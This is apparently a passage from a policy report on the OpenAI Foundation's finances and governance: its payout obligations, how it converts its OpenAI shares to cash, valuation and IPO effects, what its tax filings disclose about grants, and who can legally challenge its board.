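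Federal law also limits private benefit. A charity may help a business only if that help is incidental to its charitable work. This rule addresses some of the critics' concerns. If the foundation paid nonprofits to adopt ChatGPT and the main result was more sales, it would be helping the company's private investors. Its promise that community grantees can use any company's AI tools, or none, makes a private-benefit claim much harder to bring.

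The tax on excess benefits protects a charity's money from its insiders, and it can apply to benefits the charity provides through a company it controls. An inflated payment from the company to a foundation director could therefore trigger the tax. OpenAI reported no excess benefits in the nonprofit's 2024 return.

The directors' duty of care requires them to make informed decisions about what to spend now and what to keep for later, but it does not require them to spend 5% rather than 0.6%. The board could defend a decision to hold OpenAI shares for ten years, in the hope of giving away more later, if it had studied the question. Its defense would be much weaker if it had never discussed the question.

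These rules are better at preventing theft and waste than at making a charity generous or brave. The foundation could obey all of them while giving away a small share of its wealth and avoiding every project that might embarrass OpenAI.

### Whether private foundation rules should apply

The case for stricter rules starts with the OpenAI Foundation's close resemblance to a private foundation. The OpenAI Foundation has almost no donors, its wealth comes from a single company, and people who direct that company choose its grants. Don Howard, who runs a grantmaker that must pay out 5%, complained to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation has no required payout.

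A payout rule would also set a minimum pace for the spending OpenAI has promised. Taylor's $25 billion pledge has no deadline, but a 5% annual payout on a $167 billion stake would reach that sum in three years. Timing matters especially for AI safety, because if the greatest danger comes in the next few years, as Paul Christiano fears it might, money that arrives in 2035 could be far less useful than the same amount now.

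In 2006, Congress extended the private foundation limit on business ownership to some supporting organizations (charities that exist to help other charities) and to donor-advised funds (accounts that let donors recommend grants over time). Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury can exempt a supporting organization from the limit if its holdings are consistent with its charitable purpose. If Congress extended the limit to the OpenAI Foundation, a similar exemption could let the foundation keep control of the company.

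The best argument against applying the full set of rules is that the ownership limit could end the foundation's control of the company. Three other objections concern the foundation's grants.

- **Speed.** At $10 million a grant, $8.35 billion would mean 835 grants a year, or about 16 a week. The foundation's small staff would struggle to check them all. It might send most of the money to large universities and hospitals that can absorb it, which would leave less for new groups that test AI models.
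- **Lobbying.** A private foundation can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, but it cannot earmark a grant for that purpose. The foundation could no longer directly fund a campaign for a stricter AI law, one of the clearest signs that it was willing to act against the company's interests.
- **Tax.** If the foundation sold $8.35 billion worth of shares and nearly all of the proceeds were gain, the 1.39% tax would cost about $116 million. That is almost three times what it gave away in 2025.

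A fixed payout would shrink the value of the endowment only if OpenAI's share price grew slowly. If the foundation sold 5% of its ordinary shares each year, its 26% stake would fall to about 16% after ten years, even without dilution, but the shares it kept would gain in total value as long as the price rose by more than about 5.3% a year. OpenAI's leaders expect much faster growth than that, so they are poorly placed to argue that a 5% payout would ruin the charity.

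Aprill examines what would follow if the foundation were reclassified as a private foundation, but she doesn't treat this as a simple remedy, and she has concerns about some of the current rules for both public charities and private foundations. Reclassification might accomplish little because a private foundation can meet the payout rule by giving money to a donor-advised fund, which has no deadline for passing it to working charities. It can also meet the rule entirely with uncontroversial grants.

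A narrower law could apply to any public charity that controls a very large business. It might require a payout that rises to 5% over several years and include the section 4943(g) condition that most of the charity's directors have no role at the company. It would not need to limit how much of the company the charity could own.

If Congress adopted only one of these measures, requiring a majority of separate directors would do more to address the critics' fear of biased grants than requiring a 5% payout. The payout rule would force the present board to spend far more, but the nine dual directors could give all of it to Alzheimer's research. A board with a majority of separate directors could still give too little, but it would have less reason to reject grants whose results might hurt OpenAI.

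## How the foundation turns shares into money for grants

The OpenAI Foundation must turn some of its OpenAI stock into cash to make large grants. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to Slashdot's description of the tax filing. To raise money it can sell shares, collect dividends, borrow or ask for gifts. It appears to sell shares, but it has not said how many, to whom or at what price.

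### Where the money for 2026 came from

Taylor did not explain in March 2026 how the foundation would raise the $1 billion or more it planned to spend over the next year, but in May he testified that its ability to sell shares had financed its work. The foundation reportedly paid out several hundred million dollars in grants in the eight months to early December. At the price investors paid in March, it could have raised $500 million by selling less than 0.3% of its shares.

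Dividends are an unlikely source of grant money. A company pays them to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so OpenAI would have to distribute about $4.5 billion for the foundation to receive $1 billion. OpenAI has also been spending far more than it earns. According to leaked financial documents reported by Quartz (2026), it had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft alone.

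The foundation could also keep its shares and borrow against them. But a $1 billion loan at 7% would cost $70 million a year in interest, more than the foundation awarded in grants in 2025, and the lender could demand more collateral if the share price fell. A gift from the company would be simpler, but most of it would count against the foundation in the test for public charity status.

Shareholders can sell even though OpenAI is not on a stock exchange. Private companies often arrange tender offers, in which employees and early investors can sell some of their shares at a set price. In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Thrive Capital, a major investor, was also selling part of its stake that month, according to *Thrive Capital's first investor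 letter* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither report mentions a sale by the foundation.

If the company bought the foundation's shares, the nine dual directors would have duties to both the buyer and the seller. The foundation should want a high price and the company a low one. On a $1 billion sale, each 1% difference in price is worth $10 million. The foundation could avoid most of this problem by selling to outside investors, or by charging the company the price outsiders had recently paid.

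### What the stake is worth

The foundation's stake can grow in value while its percentage of the company shrinks. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, existing holders are diluted, meaning they own a smaller part of a company that now has more cash. The new percentage is the old one multiplied by the company's value before the investment and divided by its value afterwards.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) valued the company at $730 billion before the funding round that closed in March 2026, which made a 26% stake worth about $190 billion. Investors put in $122 billion, which raised the company's value to $852 billion and diluted a 26% stake to 22.3%. OpenAI put the foundation's stake at "over $180 billion". It may have rounded down, or the foundation's percentage may already have fallen below 26%, for example because the company had issued shares to employees.

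The 22.3% figure depends on investment that OpenAI may not have received. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment was contingent on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If Amazon receives the shares for that $35 billion only when it pays for them, the foundation would own about 23.2% until then.

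By December OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The round had not closed. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that the company had secured about $11 billion by early November.

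The table leaves out the rights to more shares and assumes that the foundation has sold very little. The last row applies only if OpenAI raises the full $20 billion.

| Date | Company's value | Foundation's percentage | Value of its ordinary shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, restructuring | About $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| March 2026, before new money | $730 billion | 26% | $190 billion |
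| March 2026, after new money | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Round still open in December 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 21.9% | $274 billion |

Until that round closes, $190 billion is the safer figure. The cut in the target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion reduced the stake's potential value by about $33 billion, more than the foundation's whole $25 billion commitment. All these values come from investors who bought small parts of the company, so nobody knows what price the foundation would get if it sold most of its shares at once.

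#### The rights to more shares

The $26.8 billion in share rights is probably the value of the foundation's warrant, which OpenAI describes as a right to buy shares at a set price. The warrant expires after 15 years, around October 2040, and the further the share price is above the set price at that point, the more equity the foundation receives.

Suppose the set price is $100 and the shares are worth $120 at the end. The right to buy one share is then worth $20, or a sixth of a share. If the shares end at $90, the right is worth nothing. The $26.8 billion is therefore an estimate of what a chance at a very large payment is worth today. The warrant makes up about 16% of the foundation's reported wealth, but it cannot pay for grants in the next few years unless its unpublished terms let the foundation sell it or borrow against it.

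### What a public listing would change

OpenAI has repeatedly delayed its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public. In June 2026, Sam Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, OpenAI instead said it was putting safety first, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), and Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush. Both reasons could be true. By 1 December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

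A listing would give the foundation a daily market price and far more potential buyers. It would also bring new restrictions:

- **Lock-up.** The banks that run an IPO usually make existing shareholders promise not to sell for a period, often 180 days. If OpenAI listed on 1 April 2027 on those terms, the foundation could not sell until late September. At $1 billion a year, it would need about $500 million in cash beforehand to keep making grants.
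- **Limits on volume.** Under US securities rules, a shareholder that controls a listed company can generally sell up to 1% of its shares on the open market every three months, or more if trading is heavy. For a company worth $1.25 trillion, that is $12.5 billion a quarter, so the limit would hardly matter.
- **Public reports.** Anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares generally has to report a sale within two business days. Investors would learn quickly that the foundation was selling, and so would the public.
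- **Inside information.** The foundation could not sell while its directors knew important facts that the market did not, unless it had committed to the sale in advance.

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and no public version was known by early December. The public version will have to describe major shareholders, so it could reveal the foundation's current percentage stake and its warrant terms. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to pause the IPO or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of its governance. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. It also wants the foundation to publish any written approvals it gives for the IPO.

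### Who decides when to sell

The foundation's board decides when to sell, and nine of its eleven directors also have to think about how a sale would affect the company. In late 2026, for example, OpenAI was struggling to find buyers for $20 billion of new shares. Its annualized revenue had been flat at about $50 billion for two months, and its performance that quarter was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes.

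A director who thought only of the charity might see this as a reason to sell some shares quickly, but a director of the company would worry about the foundation competing with it for investors. Those investors might also wonder whether the controlling shareholder knew something they didn't. The conflict gets worse as the foundation tries to give away more, because a $1 billion sale would add only 5% to the shares on offer, while a $5 billion sale would add 25%.

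Separate directors would not fully solve this, because even Kolter and Christiano hear much of the company's confidential information as observers. A seller who hides important bad news from a buyer risks a fraud claim, even when the company is private. The foundation may therefore be least able to sell shares when its directors know bad news about the company, which is when they have the best reason to sell.

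Selling on a fixed schedule would help with both problems. The board could decide a year ahead to sell 0.5% of the foundation's ordinary shares every quarter, which would raise about $950 million a quarter at the March price. Investors would have little reason to read such a sale as a sign of doubt, and the directors would not have to choose when to sell. The foundation would sometimes sell at a bad price, but its proceeds would not all depend on the price on one date. The foundation has not said whether it has such a schedule.

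### Whether to hold the shares or diversify

The first argument for holding the shares is their growth. The foundation's ordinary shares gained about $60 billion in the five months after the restructuring. If it had sold half of them when the restructuring closed, it would have missed about $30 billion of that gain, enough to cover its entire $25 billion commitment. OpenAI's leaders also expect a higher price at the IPO, so the foundation has a reason to wait if it agrees with them.

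Selling shares would also make it easier for other shareholders to remove the directors the foundation chooses. With the foundation's stake at 22.3%, they would need about 86% of their own votes, assuming one vote per ordinary share. If the foundation sold half its shares, they would need 75%. This is a good reason not to sell very large amounts, but a weak reason not to sell 1% or 2%.

EyesOnOpenAI argues that the foundation should diversify because its shares could crash. Suppose the foundation has promised $10 billion in grants and holds $190 billion in shares. It can sell enough shares now to cover the grants, or wait a year. The table shows what it would have left after paying the grants.

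| Change in share price over the year | Sell first | Wait | Part of its shares sold by waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls 60% | $72 billion | $66 billion | 13.2% |
| Rises 60% | $288 billion | $294 billion | 3.3% |

Selling first uses 5.3% of the shares in either case. The possible gain and loss from waiting are both $6 billion, so the amounts alone are not a reason to sell first. But $6 billion matters more to a foundation with $66 billion than to one with $294 billion. The foundation might also respond to a crash by cutting grants instead of selling at a low price, which would most hurt a laboratory that had hired staff because it was promised a grant.

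When the foundation should sell shares also depends on what the grants are for. A serious accident involving an OpenAI model could make safety research more urgent and reduce the value of the shares at the same time. The foundation should therefore move the money for safety out of OpenAI stock first. Holding shares is a reasonable way to prepare for grants to workers who lose their jobs to AI, because OpenAI might be most valuable when many people need that help.

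The urgency of the foundation's work is another reason to sell shares sooner. Not For Private Gain points out that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which makes slow grantmaking hard to explain. A small staff is a more likely cause than a shortage of buyers. The foundation's planned $1 billion is only about half a percent of the value of its shares, and employees sold seven times as much in a single tender offer.

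If the foundation diversifies into investments that earn too much interest, it could lose its public charity status. Investments that grow in value but pay little income would be safer for its tax status, but many of them would fall in the same crash as OpenAI's shares.

### The proposal to give the government 5%

The foundation could also lose shares without receiving any cash for them. *OpenAI Offers US Government a 5% Equity Stake* (Torres, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman was in talks with the Trump administration about giving 5% of OpenAI to a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Not For Private Gain describes a broader proposal in which several AI companies would each give the government a 5% stake. In September it found that OpenAI had not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which could include the foundation's.

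At the $852 billion valuation, 5% of the company is worth $42.6 billion. The cost to the foundation would depend heavily on the method:

| Source of the government's shares | Cost to the foundation | Its percentage afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New shares, which dilute every holder equally | About $9.5 billion | 21.2% |
| The foundation's own shares | $42.6 billion | 17.3% |

If the foundation supplied all the shares, Microsoft and the other investors would give up nothing. Not For Private Gain objects that this would give OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, whose investors would be diluted. The dual directors would have a direct conflict of interest, because sparing the company's other stockholders would cost the charity an extra $33 billion.

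A charity can give money to a government for public purposes, so such a gift would not automatically be illegal. But the directors would have to explain why it served OpenAI's mission better than $42.6 billion in grants would. A gift made mainly to win political favor for the company would be very hard to defend. The restructuring agreements do not clearly require the foundation to notify the attorneys general before it gives away ordinary shares.

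## What the public can see of the grants

The value of the foundation's OpenAI stake at the end of 2025 became public only in December 2026, after The New York Times obtained the foundation's tax return. The foundation announces some grants voluntarily, but it is required to name recipients only in its yearly return, where a grant can take nearly two years to appear.

The table lists the main ways the public can learn about the foundation's giving.

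| Channel | Who owes it | What it must show about grants | When it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal tax return (Form 990) | The foundation | US organizations that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose | 4½ to 10½ months after the year ends |
| California charity filings | The foundation | A copy of the return, plus audited accounts if yearly revenue is $2 million or more | With the return; accounts within nine months |
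| Report on the mission | The company | Nothing specific | At least once a year |
| Foundation's website | Nobody (voluntary) | Nothing | Whenever the foundation chooses |
| Securities filings | The company, if it lists its shares | Large dealings between the company and the foundation, but not grants to others | Shortly before the listing, then every year |

### What the tax return shows about each grant

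A US charity must give its three most recent Form 990 returns to anyone who asks. Schedule I of the form lists grants to US organizations. OpenAI's Schedule I for 2024 has 22 entries for 21 recipients, because the University of Michigan appears twice. The amounts add up exactly to the $7.6 million in grants reported elsewhere in the return, so the list is complete.

The 22 entries are also very brief. Fourteen give the purpose as "Superalignment Research Grant", after OpenAI's name for research on controlling AI much more capable than people. A reader can see that Stanford received $524,000, but not which researchers got it, what they studied or whether they needed OpenAI's permission to publish.

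The largest grant, $1 million, went to Meridian Prime, a Brooklyn organization, for an "AI Safety Fund". If Meridian Prime passed the money on to others, as the fund's name suggests, the return does not name the final recipients. Another $500,000 went to Turnio, the only recipient that was neither a charity nor a government body. The stated purpose, "LLMs for Education/Health/Economics", reveals almost nothing about what Turnio had to do for the money.

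Charities must also describe how they monitor their grants. OpenAI wrote that it "may require" a written agreement or regular reports, depending on the recipient and the type and size of the grant. Almost any policy would fit that description. Charities must also state on Schedule I whether they keep records of their selection criteria, but they do not have to publish the criteria.

The public learns even less about grants to individuals or to organizations abroad. A charity reports how many individuals it funded and the total amount it gave them, and it lists grants to foreign organizations by region without naming the recipients. The nonprofit reported no grants of either kind for 2024. That could change, because the OpenAI Foundation now describes one of its programs as helping communities "worldwide".

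A private foundation would have to disclose more. On its return, Form 990-PF, it lists every grant it paid during the year and, separately, every grant it approved for future payment. A public charity reports its unpaid grants only as a single total. If the OpenAI Foundation approved a three-year, $10 million grant to a laboratory, it might report the full amount in the first year or only the part that had come due, depending on the grant's conditions, and a reader might not be able to tell which.

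### What the return shows about OpenAI and the directors

#### Dealings with the company

The 2024 return lists 13 related OpenAI entities, including subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and Singapore. The nonprofit reported that related organizations performed services for it, shared facilities or other assets with it, and reimbursed some of its expenses. It gave no amounts, because the form requires them only for certain relationships and for transactions above a certain size. A future return could therefore show that the company helped the foundation but not how much the help was worth.

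The nonprofit said on its return that it did not share paid employees with related organizations. But the same return shows that its secretary split each week between the nonprofit and those organizations, and that both paid the secretary. There may be a technical explanation for this apparent conflict, but a reader who looked only at the yes-or-no answer would get the wrong impression.

OpenAI also wrote in the return that its contracts with the nonprofit had to be on terms at least as favorable to the nonprofit as those unrelated parties would agree to. If that rule survived the restructuring, the foundation should never pay more than the market price when it buys OpenAI tokens for its grantees.

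#### Dealings with insiders

Schedule L covers a charity's loans, grants and business dealings with insiders, and the nonprofit reported none for 2024. An organization counts as an insider only if directors, officers, major donors or their relatives together control more than 35% of it. If one director owned 30% of a company that received a grant, and no other insider owned any of it, the company would not count as an insider.

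California's registration form is broader, requiring a charity to disclose financial transactions with any organization in which a director has any financial interest. But like Form 990, it leaves out the company's own contracts with directors' businesses.

The return gives less detail about who holds a stake in OpenAI. The nonprofit reported that three of the people it listed had taken part in an equity-based pay plan at a related organization in 2024. Charities are supposed to name such people on the form and give the amounts, but the nonprofit did neither. It said only that these interests had a liquidation value of zero when granted. The omission matters because someone who helps choose grants may be less willing to fund a critical study that could lower the value of their own holdings.

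#### Policies and records

A charity must also answer questions about its governance. Besides its conflict policy, the nonprofit reported having a whistleblower policy and keeping records of its board and committee meetings. It also reported that its directors elect the board, so outside members and donors have no vote.

By the 2024 return, an audit committee composed only of independent directors had replaced the secretary as supervisor of the conflict policy. The committee also reviews and approves the tax return before the other directors receive it.

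But the public cannot read the policy. A charity must say how it makes its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements available, and OpenAI answered, "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

An accountant compiled or reviewed the nonprofit's 2024 accounts but did not audit them, which was reasonable for a charity with less than $700,000 in revenue. California requires an audit once a charity's yearly revenue reaches $2 million, and the charity must make the audited accounts available to the public within nine months of the end of the year. The foundation should easily pass that threshold in any year it sells enough shares to fund its planned grants. If it does so in 2026, its audited accounts for that year would be due by 30 September 2027, about six weeks before the latest date for its tax return. They would show its total giving but would not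 have to name the recipients.

#### Comparing one year with another

Tax returns are more useful when compared across years. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, traced the mission's wording through the nonprofit's filings and found that the word "safely" had disappeared. The change is easy to overstate, because the mission that legally binds the nonprofit is in its certificate of incorporation, not its tax return, and elsewhere in the 2024 return OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity".

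Similar comparisons could show whether the foundation's giving is moving toward or away from work that might embarrass OpenAI, but only if the foundation describes its grants in more detail. In 2024 the nonprofit reported all its charitable work as a single program. If the foundation keeps doing this, readers will have to add up hundreds of entries in Schedule I to find what each program spent.

### How long a grant can stay out of sight

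A charity whose financial year ends in December must file its return by 15 May, but it can get an automatic six-month extension. Sam Altman signed the 2024 return on Monday 17 November 2025, the last day of the extension because the 15th fell on a Saturday. The restructuring had closed 20 days earlier, so the return described an arrangement that no longer existed, in which the foundation held a "small investment interest" in the business. By then the foundation owned about a quarter of the company.

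The extended deadline for the 2025 return was 16 November 2026, and the Times reported on the return on 1 December. Judging by the excerpt in Slashdot, the return added little about grants, because the foundation had announced nearly all of its 2025 giving a year earlier.

The delay will matter more for grants that the foundation does not announce. A grant made in January 2026 belongs in the 2026 return, which is due on 17 May 2027, or 15 November 2027 with an extension. The public might wait 22 months to learn about it, compared with about 11 months for a grant made in December 2026. If the January grant paid for an 18-month study of an AI model, the study could end before the public knew who had funded it.

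Returns are also a slow way to check the foundation's promise to spend $1 billion, because the year the promise covers runs into 2027. The foundation can file its 2027 return as late as 15 November 2028. Until it does, the public will have to rely on the foundation's announcements or on journalists' sources.

### The yearly report that the company owes

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates "progress toward its mission". Delaware's terms require the same. The report must be fully public, but neither state specifies its contents.

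This goes further than Delaware's ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which requires a company to give its stockholders a statement every two years but not to publish it. However, that law is more specific about content. The statement must cover the board's objectives, how it measures progress, the facts on those measures, and an assessment of how well the company has done. OpenAI could satisfy the attorneys general's wording with a much vaguer document.

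The company has to produce this report, but the foundation doesn't have to produce an equivalent. The company could write about its models and products without mentioning the grants. It could also give the grants a lot of space, as Not For Private Gain expects, because philanthropy is the part of the foundation's work that OpenAI has been most willing to discuss. Extensive coverage might support critics who call the foundation a corporate social responsibility program, since the company would be taking credit for a charity's spending.

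The first report was due around 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI had not published one by September, and no published report was known of in early December. The memorandum's phrase "at least annually" most naturally means within twelve months, but the memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of 2026.

Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the first report, nearly all of them about how the foundation oversees the company. Two would also help outsiders judge the grants: how directors handle their conflicting loyalties, and what staff, money and technology the company has provided for oversight. The group wants specific figures on those resources that the public can track from year to year. On the grants themselves, it wants OpenAI to explain why the foundation's spending is fast enough and why it goes to the most important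 opportunities.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called for stronger safety rules in California, including independent audits. *OpenAI Report Card*, published around the anniversary, objected that the company had "yet to show the implementation and transparency it says is needed". That criticism is about safety, but it applies just as well to the foundation, which plans to fund independent testing and publishes little about its own decisions.

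### What a stock market listing would add

OpenAI had filed draft listing documents by mid-June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). It can keep them private until 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors. The public will then see a great deal at once. Anthropic's filing, for example, disclosed a $1.26 billion operating loss on $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months, according to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). Similar figures for OpenAI have mostly come from leaks.

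The filings could reveal dealings that Form 990 leaves out, though they would not list the foundation's grants. US securities rules generally require a listed company to disclose transactions above $120,000 with its directors, its executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. The foundation would almost certainly be one of those owners. If it bought $5 million of OpenAI tokens for its grantees, or sold shares back to the company, OpenAI would probably have to disclose the amount.

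A listed company also has to file its most important contracts. These could include the company's agreement to supply the foundation with free staff and technology. OpenAI might argue that this agreement is too minor to matter to investors, or it might file the agreement with parts blacked out. The securities rules exist to protect investors, so they are least helpful on questions that matter only to the foundation's beneficiaries, such as why the foundation might turn down a $5 million safety study.

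### The foundation's website and other funders' databases

The foundation could close much of this gap voluntarily. On 1 October 2026, its home page described three programs and linked to six posts from the previous two months, on subjects such as health data and forecasts for small farmers. It also linked to the terms of use and the privacy and cookie policies, but not to a list of grants, a tax return or a conflict-of-interest policy.

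The foundation's posts can describe a grant in much more detail than a three-word entry on a tax form. But the foundation chooses which grants to write about and when, so a reader cannot tell whether a program has made other grants that the foundation has not announced.

Some large funders publish searchable databases instead. The Gates Foundation's includes the recipient, purpose, amount, date and length of each grant. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also names all its recipients, which shows that a foundation that owns a company can be this open. A database would take the OpenAI Foundation little extra work, because it already has to collect most of the information for its tax return. It could publish its list of grants every three months instead of waiting for the tax deadline.

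Coefficient Giving, which used to employ the OpenAI Foundation's head of life sciences, has gone further and published its reasoning for some grants, including one to OpenAI. In 2017, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it recommended $30 million for OpenAI's nonprofit. It disclosed on the grant's web page that two OpenAI researchers were advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director. One of them, Paul Christiano, is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. The disclosure gave readers the information they needed to question whether the decision was impartial.

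### What no rule makes public

Several of the most important facts about the directors' other interests became public only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* credits evidence from that case with revealing the overlap between OpenAI's contracts and its leaders' personal investments. Kolter's account of the Safety and Security Committee's requests to delay models also came from testimony. Lawsuits can force such disclosures, but the public can't rely on them for information every year.

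No regular filing would show how the foundation's board reached a decision on a grant. The table lists the main things that stay private, with the best reasons for and against keeping them private.

| Information | Reason to keep it private | Reason to publish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected proposals | Other funders may think less of an applicant | Outsiders could see whether critical projects fail more often |
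| Reasons for decisions | Staff may write less frankly about applicants' weaknesses | Applicants could check whether the foundation treated them fairly |
| Directors' votes | Directors may avoid unpopular positions | The public could see whether dual directors vote differently from the other two |
| Recusals | An explanation may expose a director's private finances | The public could see that directors follow the conflict policy |
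| Payment schedules | Suppliers or rivals could learn when a grantee is short of money | Outsiders could see whether payments stopped after an embarrassing result |

Security is another reason for secrecy, and a strong one for grants in AI resilience. If the foundation pays a group to fix a flaw in widely used software, announcing the details could help attackers find the flaw before it is fixed. Publishing a biosecurity grant might identify a laboratory that works with dangerous samples. A group that tests an unreleased OpenAI model may have to keep the model's abilities confidential for a while.

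These risks justify delaying or omitting technical details, but rarely hiding a whole grant. The foundation could publish the recipient, the amount and a general purpose such as "software security", then add the rest once the danger had passed. In the few cases where even the recipient's name would be dangerous, it could publish the number of such grants and their total value.

Even an excellent database would not settle the central dispute about the shared board, because it would list only approved grants. Suppose 40 groups apply to test OpenAI's models, staff recommend ten of them, and the board approves four. The database would list four grants for testing the company's models, which might look like good evidence of independence, but it would omit the six projects that staff supported and the directors turned down.

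The foundation could publish those three numbers for each program every year without naming rejected applicants. It could also state how often directors withdrew from a decision. The numbers alone would not prove bias, since the six rejected studies might have been too expensive or too similar to the other four. But if the board rejected most of the testing grants that staff recommended and hardly any of the health grants, the directors would need to explain the difference.

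## Who can make the board answer for its grants

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the clearest power to challenge how the OpenAI Foundation spends its money. The IRS and the foundation's own directors have narrower powers, while rejected applicants and the public can usually only complain. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any official had taken action over the foundation's grants.

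### Who could bring a case

An attorney general can demand a charity's records and ask a court to make its directors account for their spending, repay money they lost by breaching their duties, or leave the board. California's power covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets there, according to the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI. A letter to Rob Bonta from OpenAI (2025) shows that the scope of that power and the choice between California and Delaware law were in dispute before the restructuring. The memorandum settles part of this. A San Francisco court hears disputes under it, but Delaware law defines the directors' duties.

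The strength of a case would depend on what the foundation had done. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What the foundation does | Argument against it | Why the case could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives away 0.5% of its wealth a year | The directors never seriously considered how much to spend | No law sets a figure for public charities |
| Takes five years to fund urgent safety research | The money arrives too late to serve the mission | The directors can say they were waiting for better projects |
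| Buys $50 million of ChatGPT subscriptions for other charities | The spending mainly benefits the company's investors | The charities may have wanted the subscriptions, and the price may have been fair |
| Rejects a study that could delay an OpenAI model | The directors put the company first | The board can give an ordinary reason, or none |

The subscriptions would be the easiest to challenge, because a court could examine a payment, a price and a seller. In the other three cases, the business judgment rule would help the directors. Under that rule, courts generally accept decisions that directors made in good faith, with enough information and without a conflict of interest. A judge might defer less to the nine directors who also sit on the company's board. But the state would still have to connect their company seats to a particular decision, which could be hard because a study that would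 embarrass the company might also be too expensive to fund.

Besides taxing excess benefits to insiders, the IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption in extreme cases. Revocation would hurt the people the grants are meant to help, because the foundation would owe tax on its gains when it sold shares. If it sold $1 billion of shares and nearly all of that was gain, it would owe about $210 million in federal tax at the 21% corporate rate. The IRS also keeps its examinations of charities confidential, so someone who reported the foundation might never learn the outcome.

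A director who disagrees with the board can vote against it, ask for records or alert an attorney general. It is less certain that the director could also sue. California law lets a single director of a California charity sue over a breach of charitable trust, and the state's supreme court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that directors can continue such a case after they lose their seats. That protection would matter to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two nonprofit-only directors, because the board elects its own members and the other nine could decline to re-elect them. But the foundation is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's supreme court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that a director of an ordinary company could not sue on its behalf merely because he was a director.

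### Why applicants and the public usually cannot sue

The law leaves it to attorneys general to hold the board accountable for its grants. If everyone the foundation is meant to benefit could sue over grants they disliked, it might spend more time defending lawsuits than doing charitable work. A rejected applicant has no legal claim either, because nobody is entitled to a grant.

An organization with a signed grant agreement is in a stronger position. Suppose the foundation agreed to pay a laboratory $3 million over three years and stopped after the laboratory published an embarrassing result. The laboratory might be able to sue for breach of contract, depending on the agreement's terms for stopping payment. It could recover the money it was promised, but it could not make the board fund other critical research.

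People who want the IRS to be stricter with a charity face a similar problem. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients challenged an IRS ruling that let hospitals qualify as charities while offering less free care. The US Supreme Court held that the patients had no right to sue.

Outsiders can still petition an attorney general. The April 2025 petition from EyesOnOpenAI's members formally obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petitioners wanted him to go to court over the charity's assets, but he negotiated the memorandum instead. In California, a private person can also sue in the state's name, as a "relator", but only with the attorney general's permission. This could let a well-funded group do work the state has no staff for.

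### What the restructuring agreements let the states check

The California memorandum commits the foundation to carrying out its charitable purpose but sets no amount or pace for grants. California can enforce this commitment as a contract, in addition to using its general powers over charities, but a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity rules out very few grants.

The memorandum's other supervision clauses mostly concern control of the company:

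- **Advance notice.** The 21-day notice rule for changes of control and weaker Class N shares also covers changes to the company's mission and moving either headquarters out of the state. The foundation would therefore have to warn Bonta before moving its office to Nevada, but not before halving its grant budget.
- **Meetings.** Senior company managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, twice as often as members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee.
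- **Experts.** The state can hire experts and charge the foundation their reasonable costs, but only to review transactions that require the 21-day notice. If Bonta wanted a specialist to examine the foundation's AI safety grants, his office would have to find the money.

The meetings are the most promising of these for overseeing grants, because OpenAI must work with the state on each agenda and provide timely information about its operations and progress toward its mission. Bonta's staff could ask for a list of rejected safety proposals. Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often the meetings take place or what they cover, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff have asked. As of September 2026, it also knew of no event that had required the 21-day notice, so the state had probably never had reason to use the clause on experts.

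If OpenAI broke the memorandum, California could take it to the San Francisco court. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. Going to court works well for enforcing a clear obligation, such as adding a second nonprofit-only director by a certain date. It would be much harder to prove that the foundation had failed to carry out its charitable purpose by giving away 0.5% of its wealth instead of 2%.

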